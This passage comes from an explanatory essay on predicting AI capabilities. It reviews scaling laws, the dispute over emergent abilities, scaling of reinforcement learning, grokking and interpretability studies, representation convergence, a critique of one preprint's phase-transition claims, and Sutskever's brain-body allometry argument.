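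Another prediction of the theory matches the evidence poorly. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the exponent for data should be α/(α + 1), where α is the exponent for size, so it should always be the smaller of the two. The corrected Hoffmann value of 0.348 for size implies 0.258 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. Hoffmann's faulty fit gave 0.285, which is much closer to the theory. The mismatch may arise because Michaud and colleagues treat parameters and data as separate limits, although they note that in practice one can partly substitute for the other.

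The two explanations can be compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes a single model that has a critical threshold and includes both explanations as special cases. Where this model resembles Michaud's, the network learns its quanta gradually and in parallel instead of one at a time.

### Training curves with the same shape

A more detailed regularity concerns the whole course of training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained networks of about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the next pixel in small images or the next move in chess games. Each network trained for the length of time that makes the best use of computing power at its size. Larger networks trained for longer and reached a lower loss, so their curves looked different. The group then measured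 time as a fraction x of each training run, and divided the reducible loss at each moment by its final value:

ℓ(x) = (loss at x − E) / (final loss − E)

After this rescaling, the curves for all sizes fell onto a single curve. When the step size shrank towards zero during training, as is usual, the rescaled curves of different sizes varied less for much of the run than the loss of a single network does when training starts from different random states. This happens because dividing by a run's own final loss cancels much of the random variation in that run.

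With a constant step size, the collapse follows from the formula for loss. When training length is optimal, the size term and the data term stay in a fixed ratio as models grow, and the rescaled curve is

ℓ(x) = (r × x^(−β) + 1) / (r + 1), where r = α/β

The formula no longer contains the number of parameters. With the corrected Hoffmann exponents, r is 0.95, and every model's reducible loss halfway through training should be about 14% above its final value. The formula does not cover training with shrinking steps, for which Qiu and colleagues needed an additional model of training noise.

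Qiu and colleagues demonstrate a precise similarity across sizes within one family of networks, using the same kind of rescaling that physicists use to compare magnets of different sizes. Their title includes the word "universal", but the resemblance between families is universality only in the loose sense. Strict universality requires different systems to share critical exponents. Qiu and colleagues report that other datasets, architectures and training methods give other curves, and they compare this to changing the lattice of a magnet. A different lattice can change the magnet's curve without changing its critical exponents. For networks trained with constant steps, however, the formula above contains only exponents, so a different curve implies different exponents. These experiments also have no critical point.

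Within a family, the result has held up at larger scale. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found that the training curves of language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters collapse onto one shared curve when the models have the same number of tokens per parameter, the same schedule of step sizes and a matching setting for how long training averages over past updates. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models, whose makers had not matched these settings, did not collapse. One of Bergsma's runs departed from the shared curve, which exposed a numerical fault well before the raw loss began to rise. *Abra* (2026) reports the same collapse in six models that generate images. Training a well-designed family is therefore very predictable, but only if engineers choose the right settings at every size. A blind search would have to find those settings by itself.

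### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google collected examples of what they called emergent abilities. Larger language models had these abilities but smaller ones did not, and the smaller models' scores gave no sign that they would appear. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

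Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, its score is q^20.

| Accuracy per token | Score on 20-token answers |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.1% |
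| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

The score barely changes as accuracy per token rises to 0.80, but it climbs from 12% to 82% as accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99. The model's steady improvement therefore looks like a sudden leap if only the scores are considered.

The addition scores look much less dramatic under the same treatment. If every sum had a three-digit answer and the model got each digit right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean accuracies per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. That is a gain of about 19 percentage points per doubling of model size between the first two models, and 13 points per doubling between the second and the third. The improvement did not accelerate at all. The leap also looks sharper because the example includes no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. (Digits aren't really independent, since a mistake in carrying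 can spoil several, so this is only a rough check.)

One reply is that the strict score is often the one that matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. A smoother measure also doesn't make the strict score easy to forecast. If a researcher predicts an accuracy per token of 0.97, give or take 0.02, the score on 20-token answers could be anywhere from 36% to 82%. The researcher could tell from the smooth measure that the ability was coming, which is valuable, but could only roughly estimate the model size at which it would become useful.

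Other researchers dispute how much the explanation covers. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent" under other measures. Krakauer and colleagues mention research that attributes many emergent abilities to a predictable improvement in using examples in the prompt, together with later training to follow instructions. If that is right, one general skill accounts for many abilities that seemed to emerge separately.

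In Michaud's theory, a task that needs one quantum, or several that the network learns at about the same size, should improve suddenly however one scores it, while a task that needs many quanta learned at very different sizes should improve gradually. The theory also suggests a way to forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text, but nobody has shown that this works for a large language model.

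### What "emergence" should mean

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides of this dispute are using the wrong test. In physics and complexity science, a property is emergent when a system with many parts reorganises so that a shorter description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and velocity and ignore the molecules. The change doesn't have to be sudden or surprising.

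For a language model, Krakauer and colleagues would want evidence from inside the network that it has formed simpler internal variables and that these variables produce the ability. They discuss a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, which looks like the right kind of evidence. But a later study described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses it.

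They also object to comparing jumps in test scores with phase transitions. Temperature is a single quantity, but the scale of a model combines billions of interdependent parameters with a vast body of human writing. Water molecules follow the same simple rules before and after freezing, whereas training adjusts every parameter separately to take in knowledge from outside. An abrupt change also need not be a phase transition, since a program may start to work only when its last line is added.

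This is a good standard for claims about mechanism, and researchers who study sudden changes during training have begun to look for such internal variables. But it does not establish whether an ability can be predicted. An ability could arrive abruptly and surprise the people planning for it without any reorganisation that Krakauer and colleagues would count as emergence, or it could emerge in their sense so gradually that everyone expected it.

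They also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which they describe as doing more with less by reusing a few compact ideas across many problems. By this definition, a calculator has abilities but no intelligence. Agüera y Arcas holds that intelligence is prediction. If so, a language model's loss measures intelligence almost directly, and the scaling laws are laws of intelligence. If intelligence is instead doing more with less, a falling loss might reflect only a growing stock of separate skills. Much of the disagreement about whether the curves predict intelligence comes from this difference in definition, and better measurements of loss won't resolve it.

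### From loss to test scores

A forecaster can try to predict abilities in two steps, from resources to loss and then from loss to a test score. The second step has some support. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same collection of text have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, amount of training or architecture. But the relationship between loss and ability varies widely from task to task, and on some tasks a lower loss doesn't bring a higher score.

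Lourie and colleagues took 46 tasks from an earlier study that had argued that performance scales reliably, and checked whether each score followed a simple curve in the loss. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, as loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated too much to fit, or showed no trend.

The results also depended on choices that seem minor. Researchers measure loss on text the model has not trained on. When Lourie and colleagues switched that text from web pages to computer code, the training dataset that had looked better for one task looked worse. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and highlighted three whose trends differed. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study and followed a smooth curve in the other.

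The 39% could change with different models or methods. One yes-or-no reading test showed no trend in the study whose models covered a narrow range of loss but a clearer trend in the study with a wider range, so some of the 28 irregular tasks might become regular with more varied models. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods could overcome the difficulties they found. The 46 tasks also all came from one study, so they are not a random sample of abilities. Still, 39% is a poor result for anyone who wants to infer a particular ability from the loss curve alone.

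*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) makes a similar distinction between controlled and realistic conditions. When researchers hold the training method constant, accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute. Such trends frequently break down across models from different developers, who use different data and post-training methods.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained to forecast a model's scores from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on kinds of models and tasks absent from its training data. This is progress, but the method needs an existing record of scores to extend. An average error of 2% could also hide a large error on a single task whose scores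 rise suddenly. Averages over many tasks, including the capability indices that forecasters use, are easier to predict than scores on single tasks, for the same reason that mean fitness in Lenski's bacteria was easier to predict than the evolution of citrate use.

### Scaling reinforcement learning

Since about 2024, developers have relied increasingly on a further stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The formula for loss doesn't cover this stage, which rewards correct answers instead of accurate prediction of text.

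Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time looking for an equivalent law. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves, R₀ the share it starts from, C the computation spent and A the ceiling that R approaches. M is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply R rises. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the formula for loss.) With B = 1, the model makes 75% of the gain by three times M and 90% by nine times M.

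For a model with 8 billion parameters learning mathematics, the group fitted this curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time and accurately predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Calculating the model's final outputs at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and some recipes that were ahead early on had lower ceilings. Someone who chooses a recipe for its early lead could therefore choose the wrong one, although the fitted curve can reveal the mistake if training is stable.

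The S-shape is less certain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve flattens only at amounts of computation that most training runs don't reach, and that a straight line against the logarithm of computation fits about as well. Similarly, the two formulas for bacterial fitness nearly coincided for thousands of generations before one levelled off. The straight line can't continue forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems, but early data may not show where it will bend. Extrapolations in mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the computation used for the fit, while those for coding and planning varied more.

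The model that reinforcement learning starts from also matters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) observes that scaling laws for reinforcement learning take this initial model as given, while those for pretraining leave out the training that follows. It proposes studying both stages together in chess, because a computer can check every move exactly. The models first learn from human games and then improve through reinforcement learning.

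Developers have scaled up reinforcement learning by larger factors than these tests cover. Khatri and colleagues put the increase in reinforcement learning computation from OpenAI's o1 to o3 at more than tenfold. Their forecasts for their own two largest runs extended to only 2 and 2.8 times the computation used for the fit.

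## Grokking and other sudden changes during training

An ability can also appear suddenly while a single network of fixed size trains. In the best-studied case, grokking, a network memorises its training examples early and starts to answer new ones correctly only much later. Small networks do this on simple arithmetic, so researchers can reproduce the change repeatedly and then examine how the network works internally.

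### The original experiment

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 0 follows 96. Its main example was division, with a network trained on a random half of all possible equations and tested on the other half. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data indicated that 5 comes after 4.

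The network answered almost all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen equations hardly rose above chance for the first 100,000 steps, and approached 100% only after nearly a million. Its loss on the unseen equations rose for most of the first 100,000 steps. Anyone who stopped the run at 100,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

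The published chart has a logarithmic time axis, which makes the rise look steeper than it was. On a linear axis, the climb from chance to near-perfect accuracy could take up most of the run, so the long delay is more remarkable than the speed of the change.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues also trained networks to combine permutations of five objects. When the training set contained 25–30% of the equations, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make training five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose closer together in time. But training doesn't always find an exact rule, even when one exists. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, the networks didn't generalise in the time allowed, even with 95% of the equations.

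### One addition, step by step

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The trained network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. At frequency k, it represents the number a as an angle of k × a/113 turns, ignoring whole turns.

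Suppose the network has to add 70 and 60. The ordinary sum is 130, so the answer modulo 113 is 17. At frequency 14, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The network places 70 at 76/113 of a turn (242°) and 60 at 49/113 of a turn (156°). It represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines them with the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Here that gives 0.43 + 0.36 = 0.79, the cosine of 38°, which is 12/113 of a turn. It finds the sine of the combined angle in a similar way.
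3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 38°. The number 17 is also at 12/113 of a turn, so it gets the maximum score of 1.

One frequency doesn't separate the candidates clearly. At frequency 14, the number 9 is next to 17 on the circle and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, 17 would have a total score of 5, compared with about 1.4 for 9.

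Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. The network's answers got considerably worse when they deleted any of the five frequencies. Deleting everything except those five reduced its loss by 70%, so what they deleted was mostly noise.

### Smooth progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could look for it earlier in training. One of their measures, restricted loss, shows how well the network does with only the five key frequencies in its output. Another, excluded loss, shows how well it does on its training pairs without those frequencies. If excluded loss rises, the network has come to rely on the trigonometric method even for sums it had memorised.

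| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The trigonometric method forms; restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution disappears | Drops suddenly |

The last phase depends on weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so parameters stay large only if they keep reducing the loss. The trigonometric method solves the task with smaller parameters than memorisation needs. Once it is complete, weight decay can remove the memorised solution with little increase in the loss. Accuracy on unseen pairs therefore jumps after the network has already built the method that produces the right answers.

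This is good evidence that a sudden change in performance can have a gradual cause, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the change. Calculating restricted loss requires knowing which five frequencies the network will end up using, and Nanda and colleagues learned that from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes this as the usual procedure. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen.

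### Parity and induction heads

Sudden learning also occurs with parity, which natural selection cannot find in Valiant's model when many conditions are involved. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained various networks on parities in which only k of the n input bits matter. The networks' performance stayed flat and then improved abruptly.

Barak and colleagues showed that the network makes continual progress during the long flat stretch before it succeeds, though this progress doesn't appear in its loss or error rate. The slope that guides training is slightly different for the bits that matter, and repeated steps amplify the difference. Training therefore isn't a blind search through random combinations of bits, although the flat stretch followed by success makes it look like one.

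Even with this guidance, the number of steps on small problems grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the theoretical minimum for learners that receive only statistical estimates. A random search through the possible sets of bits would scale in much the same way, so an observer who saw only the delay couldn't tell guided learning from random search. Similarly, a long delay before an evolutionary innovation doesn't by itself show that nothing relevant was happening. In the citrate-using bacteria, for example, the mutations that prepared the way for the trait had accumulated long before it appeared.

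Language models show a sudden change of more practical importance when they form induction heads, which tends to happen within a short period early in training. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argue in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads are a major part of how large models learn from examples in a prompt.

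Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed this change in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and observed that only three of these account for the formation of an induction head. Within those three dimensions, the time until the head forms grows as the square of the input length, so an input twice as long takes about four times as long. This gives a prediction about timing, which the analysis of modular addition could not provide. But the prediction depends on reducing the problem to three dimensions, which nobody has done for the abilities that forecasters care about.

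### When grokking disappears

Grokking needs fairly particular conditions. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, the loss on seen and unseen pairs fell together, with no delay. Less weight decay made the delay much longer, and without weight decay or some other pressure towards simple solutions, their networks didn't generalise at all. However, Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their most dramatic example of grokking. They trained their networks on small random batches of equations, and they think the noise from this sampling can also help a network to generalise.

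Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained these effects as competition between memorising and a general method. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the general method needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Above some number of examples, the general method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. If this is right, a network that has grokked should stop generalising if it is trained further on too few examples, and a network trained on close to the crossover number should generalise only partly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, experiments confirmed both predictions. That makes this the best-supported explanation of why grokking happens, and it also suggests roughly what to change to prevent it.

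The size of a network's parameters at the start of training also affects grokking. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) measured how loss varies with the overall size of the parameters in *Omnigrok*. Training loss is low for any size above a certain minimum, but loss on unseen examples is low only in a middle range. If the parameters start too large, the network soon fits its training examples, but the parameters take a long time to shrink into the range where it generalises. Using this explanation, Liu and colleagues eliminated grokking on arithmetic and produced it on images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally occur.

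Grokking isn't specific to neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and other standard statistical methods, and could induce it by adding irrelevant information to the data. They suggest it may occur in any model whose search is guided by both error and complexity.

Grokking is easy to produce on purpose, but its long delay results largely from how researchers set up training. Engineers can often remove the delay and still get a network that generalises. This weakens any analogy with evolutionary transitions that assumes a long wait and a sudden change are unavoidable in learning.

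### Is it a phase transition?

Physicists distinguish two main kinds of phase transition. In a first-order transition, such as water boiling at ordinary pressure, the order parameter jumps. In a continuous transition, such as iron losing its magnetisation as it is heated, the order parameter shrinks smoothly to zero, and the critical exponent describes how quickly it does so near the transition.

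Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, made the most careful case that grokking belongs to the first kind. In one of their two models, the correct output depends on a single direction in the space of inputs, through a straight-line part and a harder cubic part. Their order parameter measures how closely a neuron's input weights line up with that direction. The control parameters are the number of training examples n, the amount of noise in training σ² and the number of neurons N. These combine into one quantity:

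u = n²s / (σ⁴dN)

where d is the number of inputs and s sets the typical size of the output weights. With everything else fixed, doubling the data multiplies u by four.

Below a critical value of u, about 30.2 for the target they chose, every neuron's alignment with the correct direction fluctuates around zero. At the critical value, some neurons align while the rest stay as they were, much as the first droplets of water form in a vapour. With still more data, all the neurons align.

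They tested this by training ensembles of 200 networks. The starting setup had 3,000 examples, 150 inputs, 700 neurons and s = 8/700. With these values, the formula gives a critical noise level of σ² = 0.18, which is about where the trained networks began to learn the cubic part. The change became sharper as they scaled up the whole system.

Rubin and colleagues' account of grokking meets the requirements for a phase transition much better than anything in the debate over emergent abilities. Krakauer and colleagues objected that the scale of a language model isn't a single quantity like temperature, but in this small model several conditions combine into a single quantity. However, a first-order transition doesn't have the critical exponents that water and magnets share near their critical points, so even if Rubin and colleagues are right, grokking wouldn't belong to a universality class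 with magnets in the strict sense.

Rubin and colleagues also studied something slightly different from the jump that Power and colleagues saw. They let training continue until the network settled into equilibrium, then examined how its final state depended on data, noise and width. In an ordinary grokking run, those conditions stay fixed while time passes, and time isn't a control parameter, so their result doesn't show when the jump will happen. They also used an approximation that replaces the particular training examples with an average over all possible ones, which, in their words, "washes out the generalization phenomena associated with Grokking". They report that the changes inside the network also appear with limited data, where there is a gap between training and test performance.

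*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) mentions several other studies that propose a "critical dataset size", a threshold in the amount of data alone. This fits both the competition between memorising and general methods and the role of n in the formula for u. The final state of a small network can therefore change at a critical point, but nobody has shown that the sudden rise in accuracy during a training run is a phase transition.

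### Whether networks find the same solution

If training always led to the same solution, an observer could predict the form of a network's ability as well as its arrival. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested whether it does on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In their main example, a network had to work out the result of performing two permutations of five objects, one after the other. There are 120 such permutations.

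The networks learned to represent each permutation as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. Mathematicians know all the basic ways of doing this, and six are useful for this task. The network that the group studied most closely used two, learning one after about 250 passes through the data and the other after about 50,000. Networks with different random starting parameters used different selections and learned them in different orders.

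Modular addition works the same way, with frequencies in place of matrices. Addition modulo 113 has 56 distinct frequencies, so there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five. The numbers reach the network as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the task favors one frequency over another, and the selection depends on chance. An observer could therefore predict the general kind of solution a network will learn, but not which frequencies it will use. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks share underlying principles (weak universality) but not the specific parts that carry them out (strong universality).

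Even the family of methods may be less predictable than that. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks built much like those of Nanda and colleagues often add by a different method. Their method, which the paper calls the Clock, adds the two angles. The Pizza method finds the midpoint between the two points on the circle and works out the answer from the midpoint's direction. When the researchers varied the networks' width and the strength of their attention mechanism, the networks switched sharply from one method to the other. Even on this simple task, some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method at once, and others used still more complicated methods.

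Large models might converge more than small ones, because fewer solutions work for a model that has to do many things well. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they do. A network represents each image or sentence as a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists shows how similar the two inputs are to the network. Huh and colleagues found that these distances become more alike across vision models and language models as the models get larger. They think the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

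According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the finding that better models are more alike holds for only one measure of similarity, which counts how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Convergence that appears in only one measure could still be real, but it would be narrower. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become easier to find as models grow. It draws on *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026), which challenges the original measurements on technical grounds.

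Even a perfect match between two models' representations wouldn't show what they represent. Two models might respond alike to horses because both represent horses, or because both respond to anything that looks like a horse in a photograph. Correlations alone can't distinguish these cases, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation as unclear. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, which isn't a representation, so representations can't literally converge to it.

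Large models may also agree for a simpler reason, because they train on overlapping collections of photographs and text whose subjects people chose. Like the large-brained vertebrates, these models did not start independently, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether any intelligent system would represent the world in that way.

### One framework for grokking and evolution

In the preprint *Emergence via Phase Transitions*, Truong (2026) goes further than any of this work and proposes one explanation for grokking, the convergence of representations, convergent evolution and the Cambrian explosion. Truong claims that in each case, several mechanisms compete until the system's energy budget falls below a critical value, and then the system settles into a single state that physical constraints alone determine. If true, this would come close to proving that emergence is predictable,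 so the evidence deserves a close look.

Truong trained small networks on modular addition in 111 runs. The main set of 90 runs varied the modulus, the share of the data used for training, the weight decay and the random seed, and 89 of them grokked. Their final accuracy on unseen sums averaged 97.45%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, whatever the settings. Truong takes this to confirm that all the networks converged to the same state.

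But Truong counted a run as having grokked only when its accuracy exceeded 95% at two successive checks. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so this definition nearly guarantees that the runs will have similar accuracies. Accuracies spread evenly between 95% and 100% would have a mean of 97.5% and a standard deviation of 1.44 points, almost exactly what Truong reports. In any case, networks with equal accuracy can work in different ways, as Chughtai and colleagues showed on this kind of task.

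The claim about phase transitions depends on the shape of the accuracy curves. Truong fitted them with

accuracy = ½ × (1 + tanh((t − t₀)/τ))

where accuracy is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, t is the training step, t₀ the step at which the network groks and τ the time that the change takes. The fit had an R² of 0.93 for individual runs, meaning that it accounted for 93% of the variation in accuracy, and 0.79 for the average of all the curves. Truong concludes that grokking belongs to the same universality class as a standard physical model of magnets.

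An R² of 0.93 is not impressive here, because a tanh curve fits almost any data that start low, rise once and level off. For example, suppose accuracy stayed at 0, rose in a straight line to 1 and stayed there, with the two flat parts together as long as the rise. A fitted tanh would still account for about 99% of the variation.

A perfect fit wouldn't establish a shared cause either. The tanh formula is another way of writing the logistic curve, which also describes how a favourable gene variant with a constant advantage spreads through a population, a process with no energy budget crossing a threshold and no phase transition. In the physics that Truong cites, the tanh describes how magnetisation changes with position across the boundary between two regions of a magnet, whereas Truong's curves describe how accuracy changes over time. Systems in the same universality class have matching critical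 exponents, and Truong didn't measure any. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the analysis of Rubin and colleagues, in which the transition is first-order.

Truong's original formula for the delay before grokking failed its first test. It implied that the delay would grow as the square of the modulus, but across seven prime moduli the delay fell, roughly as the modulus to the power −1.39. Truong reports this and replaces the formula with one in which the power is −1, but the same data can't independently test a formula revised to fit them. The preprint also contradicts itself about failed runs. It attributes four failures to the highest weight decay setting, although only three runs used that setting, and elsewhere it reports that only one of those three failed.

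In 92% of the runs, the overall size of the parameters peaked before the network grokked, typically about 1,000 steps earlier. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues, who saw parameters shrink while the trigonometric method was forming. The peak could be a useful early warning if it doesn't also appear in runs that fail to grok. However, 89 of the 90 runs succeeded, so there were almost no failures to compare.

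Truong's proof of convergence rests on assumptions that rule out a lasting influence of history. It uses a standard theorem that all starting points lead to the same end if every step brings any two possible states closer together by at least a fixed proportion. The framework assumes that its systems behave this way, and that the cost of each mechanism doesn't depend on where the system started. Truong acknowledges that the first assumption doesn't follow from the rest of the framework, but argues that it holds in particular cases, including neural networks. Lenski's citrate-using bacteria show why biologists can't take it for granted.

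Truong offers no new data on the Cambrian explosion and describes its agreement with the framework as a retrospective consistency check. The preprint does make one falsifiable biological prediction, that the genomes of yeast lineages living without oxygen should have converged more than those of equally distant lineages that use it. Confirming this would support the framework over ordinary natural selection only if shared selection pressures in oxygen-free environments couldn't produce the same pattern.

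## Scaling patterns in brains and genes

Biologists fitted power laws to animals long before anyone fitted them to neural networks. For about a century they have related a mammal's brain mass y to its body mass x by

y = a·x^b

Allometry is the study of how an animal's parts change with its overall size. The relationship is often written as y = ax^b, where x is body mass and y is the mass of the part. On logarithmic axes this formula gives a straight line with slope b, so biologists usually call the exponent the slope. One theory ties the brain to the body's surface area and predicts a slope of 0.67. Another starts from the energy the brain uses and predicts 0.75.

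This small difference has a large effect when animals differ greatly in size. A 20-gram mouse has a brain of about 0.4 grams. A 65-kilogram person is 3,250 times as heavy, so with a slope of 0.67 we would expect a human brain about 225 times as heavy as the mouse's, or 90 grams. With a slope of 0.75 we would expect 172 grams. Real human brains weigh about 1,350 grams, which is 15 times the 90-gram estimate and 8 times the 172-gram estimate.

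### Sutskever's second slope

In his NeurIPS talk *Sequence to sequence learning with neural networks* (2024), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever used this relation to argue about the future of AI. He predicted that pretraining on ever more text would end, because there is only one internet. He showed a chart of brain mass against body mass in which most mammals and the nonhuman primates lay near one line. The hominids, by which he meant extinct relatives of humans such as *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals, lay on a steeper one. He called this a "precedent", an example of a different kind of scaling in biology.

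The argument works best as an existence proof. One group took only a few million years to leave a line that holds from mice to whales, and it used the same kinds of cells. A regular curve may therefore describe only one way of scaling, rather than a limit on what evolution can do with neurons. In Sutskever's view, what AI developers had scaled until then was just "the first thing that we figured out how to scale". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* criticises him for assuming in the same talk that an artificial neuron is equivalent to a biological one. That criticism may be right, but the argument from the chart doesn't depend on the assumption.

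It does need the straight line. Earlier studies had found different slopes in different orders of mammals (groups such as rodents or carnivores), and shallower slopes among close relatives than among distant ones. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, noticed that orders of large animals tend to have shallower slopes. They replaced the separate lines with a single curve for 1,504 species:

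log y = c + d·log x − 0.019·(log x)²

The slope falls by about 0.04 with every tenfold increase in body mass, and is about 44% lower for the largest mammals than for the smallest. This single curve fitted the data significantly better than a separate line for each order. A curve also fitted better than separate lines across 1,182 bird species. Nobody knows why the relation is curved. Venditti and colleagues tested metabolic rate and the efficiency of the brain's connections, and neither explained it.

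A group with its own slope doesn't necessarily follow its own scaling law, since the different slopes of whole orders turned out to come from different parts of one curve. But that curve can't explain the hominids' steeper slope, because it gets shallower as bodies get larger.

Their line is steep because brains grew a lot while bodies grew a little, so its slope doesn't measure how much brain size increases with body size alone. *Australopithecus*, an early member of the human line, had a brain of roughly 450 grams and a body of perhaps 40 kilograms. If modern people weigh 60 kilograms and have brains three times as heavy, the slope between the two is log 3 / log 1.5, or 2.7. Researchers have to estimate these weights from bones, and if *Australopithecus* weighed 35 kilograms instead, the slope would be 2.0. If body mass hadn't changed, the line would be vertical.

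The same figures fit an unchanged exponent equally well. With a slope of 0.75, a body 1.5 times as heavy should have a brain 1.36 times as heavy. The brain actually tripled, so the remaining factor of 2.2 would come from a rise in the coefficient a, with the exponent b unchanged. We can't tell from the chart which description is right, because its hominids are successive members of a few related lineages in which both masses changed over time. A slope across species describes how brain and body mass vary together at the ends of many separate evolutionary histories, so we can't infer from it how a brain would respond if one lineage grew larger, let alone why it grew.

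Venditti and colleagues found that, after allowing for body size, brain mass evolved 23 times as fast on the branch leading to humans as in mammals generally. In their model, this is like giving the branch 23 times as long to evolve. Because random changes partly cancel, the typical amount of change grows only as the square root of time, so we should expect about five times as much change. Rates were also high on the branches leading to Temminck's mouse (20.7) and the living elephants (16.4), and a high rate can reflect shrinkage as well as growth. Primates stand out for the direction of change. Brain mass increased on more than 80% of their branches, while body mass increased on fewer than 65%, and the trend has lasted more than 55 million years.

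Sutskever is therefore right that something changed, but his chart puts the change too late and doesn't identify its cause. According to *An observation on self-play*, he had suggested a cause in 2017. He thought that once an individual's main rivals were other hominids of similar intelligence, a slightly better brain was always an advantage, however clever everyone became. He joked that at least one scientific paper supported this. Venditti and colleagues list social life as one possible cause, along with diet, maternal investment and visual control of grasping hands. Without knowing which it was, engineers can't learn from hominids what to scale next. The precedent makes a second scaling law for AI somewhat more believable, but doesn't show when it would appear or what form it would take.

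The same study raises doubts about Agüera y Arcas's examples of repeated explosive brain growth, which are bats, birds, whales and dolphins, and primates. Venditti and colleagues found a lasting trend towards larger brains in only three orders: primates, carnivores and rodents. They found none in whales and dolphins, though that doesn't rule out a single early burst. Brain size changed about 2.5 times more slowly in bats as a group than in mammals in general.

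### Counting neurons

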